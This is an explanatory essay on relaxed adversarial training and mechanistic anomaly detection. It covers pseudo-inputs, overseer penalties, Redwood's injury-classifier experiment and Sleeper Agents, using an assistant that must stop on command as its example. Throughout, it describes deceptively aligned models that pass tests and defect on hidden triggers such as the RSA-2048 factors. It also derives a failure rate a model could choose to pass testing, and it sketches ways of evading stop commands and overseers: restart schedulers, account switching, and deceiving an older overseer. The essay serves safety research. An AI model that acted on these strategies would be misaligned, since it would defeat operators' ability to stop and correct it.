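# Relaxed Adversarial Training and Mechanistic Anomaly Detection: Seeking Guarantees Beyond Tested Inputs

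## Why passing every test does not bound what a model will do

Relaxed adversarial training and mechanistic anomaly detection are two families of methods, both still at the research stage, for learning something about how an AI model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. These models are neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training gradually adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the rules such a program follows, and for a large network nobody can simply read them off the weights, so developers learn what a model does mostly by running it. They check its outputs on a collection of inputs, train it further to correct what went wrong, and run it again. Relaxed adversarial training extends this routine by letting an adversary search over descriptions of situations, or over the model's internal states, rather than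 over actual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection monitors the model in use and flags outputs with unusual internal causes.

Our example throughout is an AI assistant that runs long jobs on a company's computers and must stop when an operator tells it to. The operators have tested this in every way they could think of, and the assistant has stopped each time. How confident should they be that it will obey the next million instructions to stop?

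### Guarantees and failures

An average-case guarantee describes how well a model performs overall on a particular kind of input. For example, an assistant might stop when told to 99.99% of the time on instructions like those in the tests. A worst-case guarantee is a justified claim that, on untested inputs, unacceptable behavior never occurs or has at most a stated, tiny probability of occurring. For most software, average performance is what matters. A translation program that garbles one sentence in ten thousand is still good. But if an assistant ignores one in ten thousand instructions to stop, it might do something irreversible while it keeps running.

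No one could guarantee that the assistant never makes a mistake, so the guarantee has to cover something smaller. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) calls this acceptable behavior, and takes two conditions on it from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, its developers can be content. Second, demanding that it always behave acceptably "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder". These conditions are in tension. A model could easily satisfy "never prints the word *no*" and still wreck the company. "Never picks a worse plan than an expert would" ought to content anyone, but it is about as hard as the whole job. Stopping when told falls between these two, because it takes hardly any skill and lets the operators interrupt most other things that go wrong.

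An honest mistake is acceptable under this definition, and so is failing to do anything useful. For the assistant, unacceptable behavior means recognizing the instruction to stop and continuing anyway.

This is close to the distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the model does badly on something unfamiliar. For example, the operator types the instruction in a language the assistant hardly knows, and the job goes on. In a malign failure, the model competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. For example, it might understand the instruction but move the job to a machine the operator can't reach. Benign failures can do great damage where the stakes are high, and trying to remove them all is probably hopeless. Malign failures follow a worse pattern, because the errors consistently push toward the unintended goal. They also seem rarer, and there is more hope of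 excluding them even in the worst case, so work on worst-case guarantees concentrates on them.

(The line is not always sharp. Suppose a system guesses what its user wants and then searches all the available plans for the one that scores best on the guess. A small error in the guess is an honest mistake, but the search will then favor plans that exploit the error.)

### Goals that form during training

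*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes one way a model could get a goal that nobody intended. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer that searches through settings of a network's weights, and it may sometimes produce a network that runs its own search with its own objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below"; a plainer name is inner optimizer. The term refers to the network itself, not to a small agent inside it.

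Programmers specify the training objective but not the inner objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores. Several quite different objectives may have produced the same scores. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment, and give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate just as skillfully to a red object. The assistant could be pseudo-aligned too. "Stop when the operator says so" and "do whatever keeps the reward coming" call for the same behavior as long as the operator also controls the reward.

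People worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues a goal other than the intended one but behaves well during training because doing so serves that goal for now. A model that knows enough about its situation could work out that visible misbehavior will lead the training procedure to change its weights, and its goal along with them, while good behavior will preserve the goal until training ends. A long run of good behavior is therefore no evidence against deceptive alignment, since a deceptively aligned model would behave the same way.

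Hubinger and colleagues also argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, and that input-output behavior is not enough to determine this. Ordinary tests record only that behavior. Hubinger and colleagues did not show that training produces inner optimizers with bad objectives, and in 2019 they described the conditions that would lead to inner optimizers as very poorly understood. But a worst-case guarantee has to cover the possibility of such optimizers or give a reason to dismiss it.

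### What a clean record is worth

Leave deception aside for the moment and give the tests every advantage. Suppose each instruction to stop is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the same in testing as in use. (Statisticians say "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.) The assistant behaves acceptably on each draw with the same unknown probability p, and before any testing every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Hubinger works through this case. After m tests, all acceptable, the values of p near 1 have gained weight, and the probability density of p has become (m + 1)pᵐ. The chance that the next n uses all go well is pⁿ averaged over that density:

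∫₀¹ pⁿ · (m + 1)pᵐ dp = (m + 1)/(m + n + 1)

The chance of at least one failure in those n uses is the remainder:

n/(m + n + 1)

Suppose the assistant has passed a million tests. The chance that it fails on the next instruction is around one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure grows as people keep using it. Over the next ten thousand uses, that chance is 10,000/1,010,001, or about 1%. Over the next million, it is 1,000,000/2,000,001, or about 50%. To bring the chance of any failure in a million uses down to one in a million, the operators would need about a trillion tests without a failure.

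In practice, uses tend to outnumber checks. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which developers can pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely, but the system will produce hundreds of millions. With 30,000 checks that find no failures and 300 million uses, the formula gives a 99.99% chance of at least one failure.

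The uniform prior is harsh because it gives an assistant that fails half the time as much initial weight as one that almost never fails. Hubinger calls it conservative, and someone with good evidence from outside the tests that failures are rare could defend a lower number. But dropping the prior altogether makes the test results little more reassuring. If the true failure rate were three in a million, the assistant would still pass all of a million tests about 5% of the time, so at the customary 95% confidence, a perfect record rules out only rates above roughly three in a million. At that rate, a million uses would have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

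The risk is much lower if the operators can survive one failure. Suppose it takes d failures during use to cause irreversible harm. Hubinger's numerical experiments suggest that the probability of this is very roughly the single-failure probability raised to the power d, and lower still if the failures must be consecutive. Three failures in the ten thousand uses would then have a probability of about one in a million, compared with one in a hundred for a single failure. But this calculation treats the failures as independent once the failure rate is fixed. It therefore doesn't apply when an operator repeats an instruction that the assistant ignored for a reason, because the same reason will still apply the second time.

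Continuing to train the model while it is in use doesn't remove the difficulty either. As Hubinger points out, the distinction between training and deployment here is whether people can recover from a bad action, and a model that keeps learning will still face some situations where they can't.

### A trigger that no tester can produce

All of these figures assume that use resembles testing. Often it doesn't, because users ask for things no tester imagined and circumstances change over time. New tests fix much of this problem, but they help much less against a deceptively aligned model, which looks for differences between testing and use and behaves according to what it finds. To get i.i.d. draws from such a model, the developers would have to remove every difference it could detect. Otherwise, all of the million tests may share some detectable feature that the uses that matter lack. The number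 of relevant tests for those uses is then zero, and the formula gives n/(n + 1), which is the prior.

Hubinger gives the example of a model that behaves unacceptably only when its input indicates that the year is 2030. A tester who suspects this can enter a false date, so the date is a weak trigger. Christiano's example of a trigger, the factors of RSA-2048, is harder to get around. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and it is the product of two large primes. Any computer can quickly check two candidate factors by multiplying them, but nobody has found the right ones.

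Now suppose the assistant stops whenever an operator tells it to, unless the factors of RSA-2048 appear in its input. It passes every test because the testers don't know the factors. Even if they understood the assistant completely and found the condition in its weights, they could not write down an input that triggers it. If someone later published the factors, anyone could paste them into a document the assistant reads, and it would no longer stop when told to. Hubinger generalizes the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about.

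The trigger still works as an example, despite progress in factoring in 2026. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on December 1, 2026. The largest challenge number factored by then was 896 bits long, a record set in September, and the site extrapolates that the 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported progress against shorter keys but none that threatened keys of 2,048 bits or more. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected November rumors that one of the AI companies had a practical fast method, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).

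Another of Hubinger's triggers, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, did not exist in 2019 but does now. A model could have been set to behave badly only when it saw such a proof. This was in one respect worse than RSA-2048, whose factors were known to exist. Nobody knew whether the hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, could be proved, so an adversary could not even have shown that a triggering input was possible. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. An assistant built with that trigger in 2019 would have had a perfect record for seven years,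 but anyone could now set off its bad behavior.

It would be odd for a real model to stake its behavior on number theory. What the example establishes is a point of logic: if an adversary has to produce actual inputs, then its failure to find a bad one cannot by itself support a worst-case guarantee, however clever the adversary and however well it understands the model. How likely training is to produce anything of the kind is an empirical question, and the example has no bearing on it. A real model could also get by with something much less exact than a prime factorization, such as a collection of weak hints that a task is artificial. (A deceptive model that found no usable hint might instead misbehave at random and very seldom, which would bring it back within reach of the arithmetic above.)

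### Training on the failures that testers find

Ordinary adversarial training finds inputs on which a model does especially badly and trains the model on them. If the attacks cover the possible failures well enough, training removes those failures. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried this on a deliberately modest problem. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote one more. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used a new sentence that introduced a physical injury to any character. A second network, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence and rejected those that seemed to introduce an injury, so a catastrophic failure was an injury that the classifier let through. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler said the hope was for a system that never fails in this way "no matter what inputs" it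 receives.

The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labeled story snippets and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand until the classifier scored them as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones. In the third, contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested plausible replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, respectively. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed the same number of ordinary snippets each time.

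The classifier did become harder to attack. Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to beat the first classifier and 26 minutes to beat the last, compared with 20 and 44 minutes without the tool. The surviving failures were also somewhat milder. In the worst of ten sampled examples that beat the first classifier, a character was told to look at his hand because "It's your only one!" The worst of ten that beat the last only implied that somebody's father had died. But Redwood's own researchers, who had different ideas about where to look, could still use the tool to construct examples with direct injury.

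Ziegler and colleagues had set the classifiers to be so strict that they rejected roughly a quarter of harmless snippets, though raters found almost no loss of quality in the stories. On 100,033 fresh snippets of ordinary text, 2,447 of which contained an injury, each of the four classifiers missed two or three injuries, and the first and last both missed two. Even with every snippet labeled at least twice, these nearly clean records did not reveal a difference that had doubled the time an attacker needed. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure reliability at this level, and they call for better methods.

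The experiment is weak evidence about inner optimizers. The classifier was tiny, with 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues think many of its misses came from things it was not capable of understanding. Those failures are benign, and a larger model would presumably have fewer of them. The setup also gave the classifier no goal that it could serve by passing tests.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and colleagues came closer to the worrying case. They deliberately planted a backdoor in a language model, a behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. They then applied adversarial training, searching for inputs on which the model misbehaved and training it on them, but the backdoor survived. This can happen because training on a failure acts on whatever produced that failure. If the search finds bad behavior that occurs without the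 real trigger, training can remove that behavior but leave the rule linking other bad behavior to the trigger. The model then does better on tests but still misbehaves when the trigger appears. Because the researchers planted the backdoor, the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would ever create one. But it is evidence against the hope that training on found failures will reliably remove an existing backdoor.

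In both experiments the adversary had to supply a concrete input. Much of the later work removes this requirement, sometimes by letting the adversary search over more than inputs. The adversary might only have to describe a situation ("the input contains the factors of RSA-2048"), while someone else judges what the assistant would do in it. Or it might directly alter the network's activations, the numbers computed between input and output, as if the trigger had appeared.

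The other response is to monitor the internal causes of the model's behavior while it is in use. There is some reason to expect these to reveal a malign failure, because such a failure takes skill, and a network acquires skill only in the parts that training exercised. The parts that plan the bad behavior have therefore probably also run under other conditions, when the developers could examine them. When the factors appear and the assistant keeps working, something inside it is operating differently than it did in every test, and a monitor might detect this even if nobody had guessed the trigger.

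## Letting the adversary describe a situation it cannot build

Nobody can write down an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048, but anyone can write the phrase "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano proposed accepting the phrase as a successful attack, provided someone can judge that the model would fail on an input that fits it. Such a phrase is a pseudo-input, a description that stands in for an input nobody can construct. Relaxed adversarial training is adversarial training in which the adversary needs to find only a pseudo-input. (In optimization, to relax a problem means to drop some of its constraints so that it becomes easier to solve.)

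In each round of training, the adversary studies the model and proposes a pseudo-input on which the model seems likely to behave unacceptably. An overseer judges how likely the model is to fail in the situation described. The training procedure turns that judgment into a penalty and adjusts the model's weights to reduce that penalty. Nobody runs the model on the input itself, so the overseer's judgment replaces the observation used in ordinary testing.

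*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* first sets out a version in which a single system acts as both adversary and overseer. This system is an "amplified" form of the model, meaning the model with extra help. In the simplest case, it is a person who can consult the model before answering. The system is asked for a pseudo-input on which the model is particularly likely to do something unacceptable, and it replies with a description. It then answers yes or no to whether the model is unacceptable on that description, and the model receives a penalty of 1 if the answer is yes. The amplification is meant to give the overseer at least as much knowledge as the model it judges. Whether an overseer built from a suspect model can be trusted is a separate problem.

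### Which descriptions to allow

Christiano sets two conditions for any set of pseudo-inputs. Avoiding unacceptable behavior on all of them must still be "easy enough" for the model, and if the model does behave unacceptably on one, the adversary must be able to find that pseudo-input easily.

Adding more descriptions to the set helps the adversary but makes the model's task harder. If the set contains only complete inputs, with every character filled in, a well-behaved assistant can pass, but the adversary again has to factor RSA-2048. If the set contains every description that anyone can phrase, the adversary can propose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". This works against every model, including the best-behaved assistant imaginable, because the description itself specifies the failure, and it works even if no such input exists. Every model then gets the same penalty,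 so training has nothing to improve.

The description "an input that contains X" avoids both problems. The adversary can name X without producing it. The description also covers only the input and leaves the assistant's reaction open, so a sound assistant can obey an instruction to stop whether or not X is present.

The rule has gaps, though. "An input that contains an argument so persuasive that the assistant defies its operators" has the permitted form but still describes the assistant's reaction. X might also not exist. For example, an assistant could be set to misbehave when it sees a text that SHA-512, a standard function for scrambling data, turns into a string of zeros. Cryptographers expect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it. It seems right to penalize an assistant set up this way, but pointless to penalize one for what it would do on seeing a valid proof that 2 + 2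 = 5. Both descriptions have the form "an input that contains X" and differ only in how likely X is to appear.

### Why a stronger adversary makes for a shorter proof

Christiano also connects relaxation to verification, the attempt to prove that a system behaves well on every possible input. Searching for an attack and proving that none exists are two forms of the same problem, which optimization theorists call the primal and the dual.

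Suppose the assistant's whole input is a row of 100 switches, each on or off. The adversary tries to find a setting of the switches on which the assistant fails. The dual problem is to certify that no such setting exists, and the most direct certificate is a list confirming, for every setting, that the assistant does not fail. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, so the list would have more than 10³⁰ lines. An adversary that can only try settings one at a time faces an equally hopeless search.

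Now suppose the developers know a little about the assistant's internals. One unit counts the switches that are on, another counts the switches that are off, and the assistant fails only if the two counts add up to more than 250. Instead of setting the switches, the adversary can now set the two counts directly to any numbers from 0 to 100, whether or not a real row of switches could produce them. Each count is at most 100, so the total is at most 200 and even this adversary can't cause a failure. That one-line argument is now the whole certificate, and it covers all 2¹⁰⁰ settings because every real row of switches produces a pair of counts in that range.

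Suppose instead that the assistant fails only when the two counts add up to more than 150. It is still safe, because the counts for a real row of switches always add up to 100. But the cheating adversary can set both counts to 100 and report an attack that no row of switches could produce. The developers could then retrain the assistant to have a wider safety margin. Or they could forbid the adversary to use counts that don't add up to 100, which amounts to using a more careful proof. As with descriptions, the adversary's extra freedom makes its failure more informative, but a safe model then has to withstand attacks that could never happen.

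(Setting the counts directly is a small case of letting an adversary alter a network's activations, another relaxation that Christiano suggests.)

Established proof methods fit this pattern. With proofs in first-order logic, the adversary only has to find an imaginary world that obeys the axioms and contains an attack. With sum-of-squares proofs, which show that a quantity can't be negative by writing it as a sum of squares, the adversary offers a pseudodistribution. This is a set of averages that passes many of the checks a real probability distribution over attacks would pass, although there may be no real distribution with those averages.

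All these methods need a precise definition of failure. "The total exceeds 250" is precise, but nobody knows how to write "recognizes the instruction to stop and continues anyway" as a formula over a network's inputs and outputs. Christiano proposes keeping the relaxed adversary but giving up the formal specification. Developers start with a judge, such as a strong overseer, that can recognize a catastrophe in a concrete case. They extend the judge to evaluate the adversary's relaxed attacks too, then train an adversary against it. If that adversary finds nothing, they have statistical evidence that the model is safe, but not a certificate in the traditional sense.

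### Weighing a description by its probability

Hubinger's main change to the scheme is to replace the yes-or-no question with two probabilities. A pseudo-input becomes a predicate, α, which is a condition that is either true or false of any given input. Write P(fail) for the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on an input it meets in use. Hubinger's approximation is:

P(fail) ≈ max over α of P(α) · P(fail | α)

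Here P(α) is the chance that an input encountered in deployment fits the description α, and P(fail | α) is the chance that the model fails on such an input. The adversary searches for the α that maximizes the product of the two. The penalty is the overseer's estimate of that product for the α the adversary finds.

With this penalty, the developers no longer need a list of permitted descriptions. For "inputs that would make the model want to do harm", P(fail | α) is close to 1, but for a sound assistant such inputs practically never occur, so P(α) and the penalty are both practically zero. The valid proof that 2 + 2 = 5 adds practically nothing to the penalty for the same reason, while the factors of RSA-2048 still count, with a small weight.

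Some of these probabilities are for logical or mathematical statements, which are already either true or false, and there is no standard account of probability for such statements. Hubinger therefore suggests asking the overseer for the break-even price of a contract that pays $1 if the assistant fails on an input that fits α, with a full refund if α turns out to be false. An overseer who would pay up to 90 cents thinks the assistant would have a 90% chance of failing if α were true.

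The change also shifts much of the work from the adversary to the overseer. Suppose the adversary proposes "an input on which the assistant fails". Then P(fail | α) is 1 and P(α) is just P(fail), so the overseer has to estimate P(fail) without any help from the adversary. Hubinger considers dropping the adversary and asking the overseer for P(fail) directly, but sees two reasons to keep it. Restrictions on α can force the adversary to make its case in a form that the overseer can easily check. Developers can also train the adversary by rewarding it for descriptions under which the overseer thinks failure is likely. In one variant, the adversary is a theorem prover that has to prove that if α is true then some input makes the model fail, and it gets a higher reward for choosing an α that the overseer finds plausible.

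A reader of Hubinger's post noticed that P(α) is circular, because the inputs that turn up in use depend partly on which model people are using. For example, suppose the description is "the input includes a log of the assistant ignoring an instruction to stop". Such logs will be common if the assistant ignores instructions and rare if it doesn't. Once training has removed the failure, the description becomes improbable and the adversary stops proposing it. Training then no longer penalizes the failure, so it could come back. The reader called this a "faint worry" and suggested asking how often α would be true if training stopped now and the current model went into use. The overseer would then judge a fixed model, but it would have to reason about a deployment that never happens.

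### What a small penalty proves

The approximation errs in only one direction. Every input met in use either fits α or doesn't, so for any α whatever:

P(fail) = P(α) · P(fail | α) + P(not α) · P(fail | not α)

The last term covers failures on inputs that don't fit the description, and it can't be negative. Dropping it gives:

P(α) · P(fail | α) ≤ P(fail)

Each product is therefore a lower bound on the true probability of failure, and so is the largest of them. If the overseer's estimates are accurate, a large penalty means the model is unsafe. But if the penalty is small, the true probability of failure could still be anything above it, because the failures may lie outside every description the adversary tried. A worst-case guarantee needs an upper bound, so a small penalty is reassuring only to the extent that the adversary would have found a bad α if there were one.

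Suppose one of the company's suppliers puts a digital signature on its messages, a code that anyone can check but only the supplier can produce. The assistant always obeys instructions to stop, except when its input contains a signed message from this supplier, in which case it ignores 90% of them. One input in 100,000 contains such a message. The testers can't forge the signature, so the assistant passes every test. After ten million tests, testers using the uniform prior from the previous section would expect about one failure in the next ten million uses.

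The relaxed adversary only needs to write "the input contains a signed message from this supplier". If the overseer correctly judges that such a message appears with probability 0.00001 and that the assistant then fails with probability 0.9, the penalty is the product, nine in a million. In ten million uses, the message will appear about 100 times, and the assistant will ignore about 90 instructions to stop. If training then lowers the failure rate on signed messages from 90% to 0.9%, the expected number of failures falls from 90 to about one.

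But suppose the assistant also ignores every instruction to stop when its input contains a notice from a particular auditor, which happens once in a million uses and never together with the supplier's message. Then the true expected number of failures before training was 100 in ten million uses, not 90. The penalty left out the other ten because it is based only on the worst description. After training on the supplier's signature, the auditor's notice is the worst remaining problem. Training can continue if the adversary finds it. Otherwise, the penalty implies about one failure in ten million uses, when the real figure is about eleven.

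If k descriptions together cover every failure, then P(fail) is at most the sum of their k products, and so at most k times the largest. The largest product could therefore be as little as half of P(fail) with two descriptions, or a millionth of it with a million rare and unrelated triggers. This bound is similar to the certificate for the switches, but it is statistical and uses a list of descriptions instead of a list of inputs. Like that certificate, it proves something only if the list is complete.

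A single product, P(α) · P(fail | α), equals P(fail) whenever all the failures fit α, because the term that the lower bound drops is then zero. It doesn't matter how many harmless inputs also fit α. A footnote in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives a stricter condition, that some permitted α is true of exactly those inputs on which the model fails. Another reader pointed out that this is sufficient but not necessary, using the example of an α that is true of every input. The product is still exact in that case, since P(α) is 1 and P(fail | α) is P(fail).

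That example doesn't help the overseer, who again faces the original question. But the correction makes the adversary's task look easier, because the adversary doesn't have to guess the trigger precisely. In the case with only the supplier's signature, if one input in 1,000 contains a signed message from some supplier, the description "The input contains a signed message" covers all the failures, and the assistant fails on 0.9% of the inputs that fit it. The product is 0.001 × 0.009, again nine in a million. The overseer's job is now harder, because it has to recognize that one particular supplier will make the assistant fail. To be useful, the description therefore has to be broad enough to cover the failures but narrow enough for someone to judge.

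### Knowing that the search is complete

Christiano acknowledged that an adversary may miss some failures however hard it works. Suppose finding the Nth kind of failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 25th then takes more than a year, and a thousandfold increase in effort finds only about ten more kinds. In use, a model will encounter far more situations than any training procedure can give it, so it will fail in ways the adversary didn't find. Christiano offered this as a reason to make the adversary's job easier. Pseudo-inputs do so by letting the adversary describe inputs it can't build, but it still has to think of the right ones to describe.

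The Redwood experiment with injurious stories suggests how a search can stall. Many of the contractors used a simple tactic repeatedly, so their many successful attacks varied little. Redwood's researchers later suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of these attacks, not necessarily from becoming more robust to others. A relaxed adversary that kept proposing variations on one description could fail in the same way, with its penalty falling each round while other kinds of failure remained.

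A scheming model also puts the adversary at a disadvantage because proposing a situation is usually harder than recognizing one. The assistant only has to notice the supplier's signature when it arrives, but the adversary has to think of it beforehand. A reader who raised this with Hubinger got a partial answer. A model that plans to misbehave in some situation has, in a sense, already proposed that situation to itself, so an adversary that can read the plan doesn't have to invent it. This supports using the method against inner optimizers, whose failures would be planned, but it depends on being able to read the plan. It also doesn't help with a model that would form such a plan only after thinking longer or learning something new about its circumstances.

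The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised the general objection with Christiano that the adversary has to find every way the model could fail, because any one it misses could lead to a catastrophe. Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information could plausibly find them all. But it seemed very hard to *know* that it had, in the sense of having a strong argument that no failure remained.

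Shah also doubted that verification could fill the gap. Most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, but here the specification is the judgment of an overseer that is slow and takes many resources to run. Christiano replied that if the overseer takes somewhat more resources to run than the model, verification will also take only somewhat more. Shah was more concerned about the number of times the overseer would have to be consulted, which would be orders of magnitude greater than in training and would grow with the complexity of the environment.

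Christiano answered that this need not happen if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. Christiano counted a property as easy if, roughly, a random, untrained model already has it and any given model is close to some model that has it. If the task takes up nearly all of the model's capacity, checking an easy property might not add much overhead. Obeying instructions to stop is plausibly an easy property, because an untrained network outputs gibberish and so never continues after recognizing an instruction to stop. Shah agreed that the overhead was not a clear obstruction.

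They also disagreed about how much looking inside the model would help. Shah expected it to add some safety but no guarantee, since nobody could be sure that the tools revealed every failure in a form people would understand. Shah had also thought Christiano was assuming that models don't generalize well beyond their training data. Christiano replied that he didn't need this assumption to argue that a malign failure must draw on skills built up in training, and Shah accepted the clarification. If the argument holds, the adversary can at least focus its search on those skills.

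Christiano gave reasons to think that a complete search might be feasible and that the evidence for a malign failure will be somewhere in the model, but neither reply provides a way to tell when the search is complete. The example with the switches did provide one, because the limits on the two counts covered every move the adversary could make. An overseer who reads descriptions in English has no comparable test, so when the adversary proposes nothing alarming, the overseer can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the adversary missed it.

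## What must hold for the search to bind an inner optimizer

If the search were complete and the assistant's output were acceptable on every input it could ever receive, an inner optimizer with a bad goal might still be running inside it. But that optimizer could affect the company only through the assistant's outputs, all of which would be acceptable, so the developers wouldn't need to know its goal, or even whether it exists.

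The argument must cover every input, and it fails if it covers only the inputs that someone tested. An optimizer that can tell tests from real use can behave well during tests and wait until later to pursue a different objective. Its past high scores don't prevent this because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a model's output no longer depends on the training objective once training ends. An inner optimizer's output depends on its inner objective. Relaxed adversarial training tries to extend coverage from tested inputs to all inputs by getting judgments about inputs that nobody can build.

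Even the complete version needs a broad definition of "output". The assistant produces commands, files and code as well as text, and a hundred commands that each look harmless might together copy a job to a machine the operator can't reach. The judge therefore has to consider the combined effect of the outputs.

### Rules about outputs and rules about internals

"When an operator says stop, the assistant stops" describes a behavioral property, which concerns the model's outputs. "The assistant does not plan around being stopped" describes a mechanistic property, which concerns how the model works inside, in this case how it chooses what to do. Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), explains in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* that verifying a behavioral property requires testing every input, while inspecting the model can be enough to verify a mechanistic one. One inspection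 could then cover every input, including those that contain the factors of RSA-2048.

A rule about internals can also catch a deceptively aligned model sooner. Such a model stops when told to on an ordinary test, so it satisfies the rule about outputs. But if it stops because it has worked out that stopping will protect its goal, it already breaks the rule about internals, and a good enough inspection would find this without any trigger.

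The drawback is that the developers have to choose the internal property well. A rule against planning around being stopped, for example, should still allow harmless cases, such as an assistant saving its files every ten minutes in case it is interrupted. The developers also need an argument that every model that has the property and earns a high reward is safe. Hubinger looks for the property that is easiest to train and verify among those for which this holds, and so adds two conditions to Christiano's. It must not be too hard for an amplified overseer to verify that a model is acceptable, or for training to find such a model.

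One candidate is myopia, which means that the model optimizes only for how well it does on its current answer. A myopic model has no reason to behave well today to gain an opportunity next year. But a reader objected that a system with a time horizon of one second would still consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half. Another reader thought myopia would make models less capable. Hubinger replied that it could make them more capable when a model learns to imitate a person who consults it, because a model that looked ahead might give the person blank answers to make them easier to imitate later. Hubinger conceded, though, that without a guarantee of myopia, a capable model might only pretend to be myopic.

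### A model that chooses its own failure rate

Hubinger considers several kinds of model that could defeat the scheme. The simplest ignores a tiny, random fraction of instructions to stop. If this is an accident, the earlier arithmetic for a clean test record applies. But a deceptive model that cannot tell testing from use might also fail at random on purpose, at whatever rate suits it best.

Let p be the probability that the assistant obeys any one instruction to stop. The developers run m tests and reject it if it fails any of them. If it passes, it receives n instructions in use. Hubinger assumes that the model gains one unit if it defects at least once in use, and otherwise nothing. Its expected gain is the chance of passing every test times the chance of defecting at least once afterward:

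pᵐ(1 − pⁿ) = pᵐ − pᵐ⁺ⁿ

At the best value of p, the derivative is zero:

m·pᵐ⁻¹ − (m + n)·pᵐ⁺ⁿ⁻¹ = 0

Dividing by pᵐ⁻¹ and rearranging gives pⁿ = m/(m + n). The chance that an assistant that has passed its tests fails at least once in use is therefore:

1 − pⁿ = n/(m + n)

With a million tests and ten thousand uses, the model's best policy is to defect about once in a million instructions. It then has about a 37% chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, about a 1% chance of defecting in use. With a million uses instead, that chance rises to 50%. To keep it at 1%, the developers need 99 tests for every use.

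The uniform prior gives almost the same result, n/(m + n + 1). That prior looked too pessimistic for accidental failures, but it is about right for a model that picks its failure rate to pass the tests.

The calculation treats all uses alike. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that a deceptive model may care about some inputs more than others and defect more often on those. If defection also does the most damage on those inputs, the result is worse than the formula suggests, even when tests and uses come from the same distribution. The formula no longer applies once the model finds a difference between testing and use that it can act on, such as the factors of RSA-2048 appearing only in use. Hubinger calls this conditional defection.

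### Failures that are not yet there to find

In the remaining hard cases, an overseer could examine the assistant's present goals and plans and find nothing wrong with them.

An assistant that has learned to search for ways of doing things might finish a long job by writing a scheduler that restarts any process that ends early. When the operator tells the assistant to stop, it stops at once, but the scheduler starts the job again. The assistant had no bad goal and deceived nobody, but its search produced something that lacked the property its developers had worked to give the assistant. The product of the search can also be a new strategy that the model learns in the middle of a task. Hubinger describes the problem as "forwarding" the safety guarantee from the training process to the learning process inside the model. A deceptive model could also exploit the gap deliberately, by searching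 in a way that favors products that share its goal. The argument about outputs applies here only if the developers count writing the scheduler as an unacceptable output and the overseer understands the scheduler well enough to object to it.

Another assistant might behave well only because it hasn't thought things through. Its goal is to finish jobs, but it has never noticed that an operator who stops a job prevents it from finishing. This makes no difference on short jobs, but the assistant may have time to notice during a job that lasts a week. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment, since the good behavior depends on a defect in the model's reasoning. The overseer then has to establish both that the assistant has no bad plan and that it won't form one in any situation it might meet. Other AI systems may be looking for the information that would change its behavior.

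A model may also learn to predict what the overseer will accept and use that prediction to guide its actions. This may be harmless as long as the prediction matches the real standard, but the overseer has to look for any difference between them. For example, the assistant may have learned that the overseer objects when a stopped job continues under the same account, but never seen an objection when one continues under another account. It could then wrongly predict that the overseer would accept the switch of accounts. In the worst case, a model uses its prediction to defect only when it expects the overseer not to object. Hubinger suggests giving the overseer the model's training history, which could show how the prediction developed and whether something had shaped it to deceive.

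### An overseer made from the model it oversees

In the basic scheme, the overseer is the model plus some help, so if the model is untrustworthy, the overseer may be too. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and distinguishes it from the oversight problem of how a trustworthy overseer could make an untrustworthy model acceptable.

The proposed solution relies on training changing a model gradually. The procedure has to work only on the models that training passes through, not on every possible model. The developers can therefore build the overseer from an older version that they trust, with people involved, especially early on. The new version must not become able to deceive the old one before the next inspection.

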